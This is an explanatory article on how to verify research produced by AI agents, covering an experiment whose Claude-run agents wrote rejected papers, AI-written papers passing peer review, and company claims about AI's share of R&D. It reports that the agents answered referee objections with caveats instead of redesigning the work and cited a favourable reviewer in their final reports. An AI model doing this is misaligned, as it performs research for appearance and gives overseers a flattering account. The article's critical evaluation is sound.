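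One question was about the "personas" that LLMs can adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when new data differ from what a model for tables of data expects. Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 for LLM use, separate credits for running experiments on powerful processors, and full web access.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, fixed technical faults and wrote complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. The agents supplied code to reproduce every result, and Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented data.

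The original authors rejected both papers:

| Criterion | Personas paper | Data-table paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (1 to 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (1 to 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (1 to 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (1 to 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (1 to 6) | 2 (reject) | 1 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence (1 to 5) | 4 | 5 |

The faults were in the reasoning. Both agents started with hypotheses similar to the original authors' but abandoned them after small, weak tests. The data-table agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work and concluded that no such signal could work. Its reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this a "proof by example". Rerunning the code would confirm every number in that paper but wouldn't reveal this error.

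AI reviewers noticed such problems. The agents could send drafts to a separate copy of the LLM that acted as a referee and to three outside reviewing tools. The LLM referee never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the same objections as the human experts. But it mixed fatal objections with minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the research. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports.

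This doesn't prove that AI reviewers can tell good research from bad. Both papers deserved rejection, so a referee that rejected everything would have done just as well. A fairer test would have included the original authors' papers.

Two papers are a tiny sample. The human reviewers were also co-authors of the study, knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. Bias is a less likely explanation for the rejections, though, because the AI reviews agreed with the human ones and GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways when one experiment was repeated with it. Newer models may do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them.

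This method of checking AI-produced research is thorough, but each paper takes days of work by someone who has already spent months on the same question. No conference could review thousands of submissions this way.

### AI-written papers that passed peer review

Developers of AI research systems have also submitted papers to ordinary peer review, and Kirgis and colleagues describe two examples. The company Sakana AI submitted three papers produced by its system, The AI Scientist-v2, to a workshop at ICLR 2025. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. The company Intology reported that the ACL 2025 conference on language processing had accepted a paper by its system Zochi, though people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

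An acceptance like this shows that one paper met the reviewers' standard, but not how often the system produces acceptable work, because a developer can submit many papers and announce only the successes. If each paper had a 10% chance, a developer who submitted ten would have about a 65% chance of at least one acceptance (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Sakana's result is more informative because it includes the number of papers submitted.

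Passing review is also weak evidence that a finding is true, since reviewers mostly take the experiments on trust. A conference could learn more from such trials by having the developer register every submission in advance, then paying someone to rerun the experiments in the accepted papers.

### Credit for a discovery

People can confirm a laboratory finding and still disagree about how much an AI contributed to it. Reuters reported on 23 September 2026 that Anthropic said its LLM Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen told The New York Times that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

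Other laboratories can test whether the enzymes work as described, but that won't show who had the idea. To determine that, an independent person would need the group's dated notes and the full record of their exchanges with Claude. If the key observation was already in the researchers' messages, Claude may have done little more than develop it. Without that record, the public has to choose between two accounts from people with an interest in the answer.

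### AI companies' figures about their own research

Outsiders can examine a published paper, but they have much less to examine when an AI company describes how it uses AI in its own laboratories. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work. Anthropic acknowledges in the post that its own models produced the ratings behind these figures.

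LLM judges can be lenient or prefer the work of other LLMs, and a model that consistently overrated Claude's contribution would make the 26% too high. The increase is harder to explain this way, because the same overrating should have raised the February figure too. But if Anthropic changed the rating model or how staff recorded their work between the two dates, that could account for part of the increase.

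The experiment by Kirgis and colleagues doesn't contradict Anthropic's figure. Their agents failed to choose and pursue a good line of research, but they did well at engineering and at improving a known measure, which may make up much of a company's work. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of AI development depends on open-ended research. And 26% of the work isn't necessarily 26% of the progress, because one good idea can matter more than hundreds of routine tasks.

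Journal reviewers can't check a figure like this because the evidence is confidential code, messages and experiment records. Even a basic description may not appear in a company's own documents. In July, OpenAI advertised that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller one and saved researchers several weeks, but Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page technical report on the model doesn't mention this.

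An independent evaluator with access to the company's records could check the ratings directly. Experts would grade a random sample of tasks using the company's definition of "leads", without seeing the model's ratings. With 400 tasks, they could estimate a share of about 26% to within roughly four percentage points. The evaluator would have to draw the sample from the full list of tasks, because a company that chose the tasks could leave out those that didn't support its figure.
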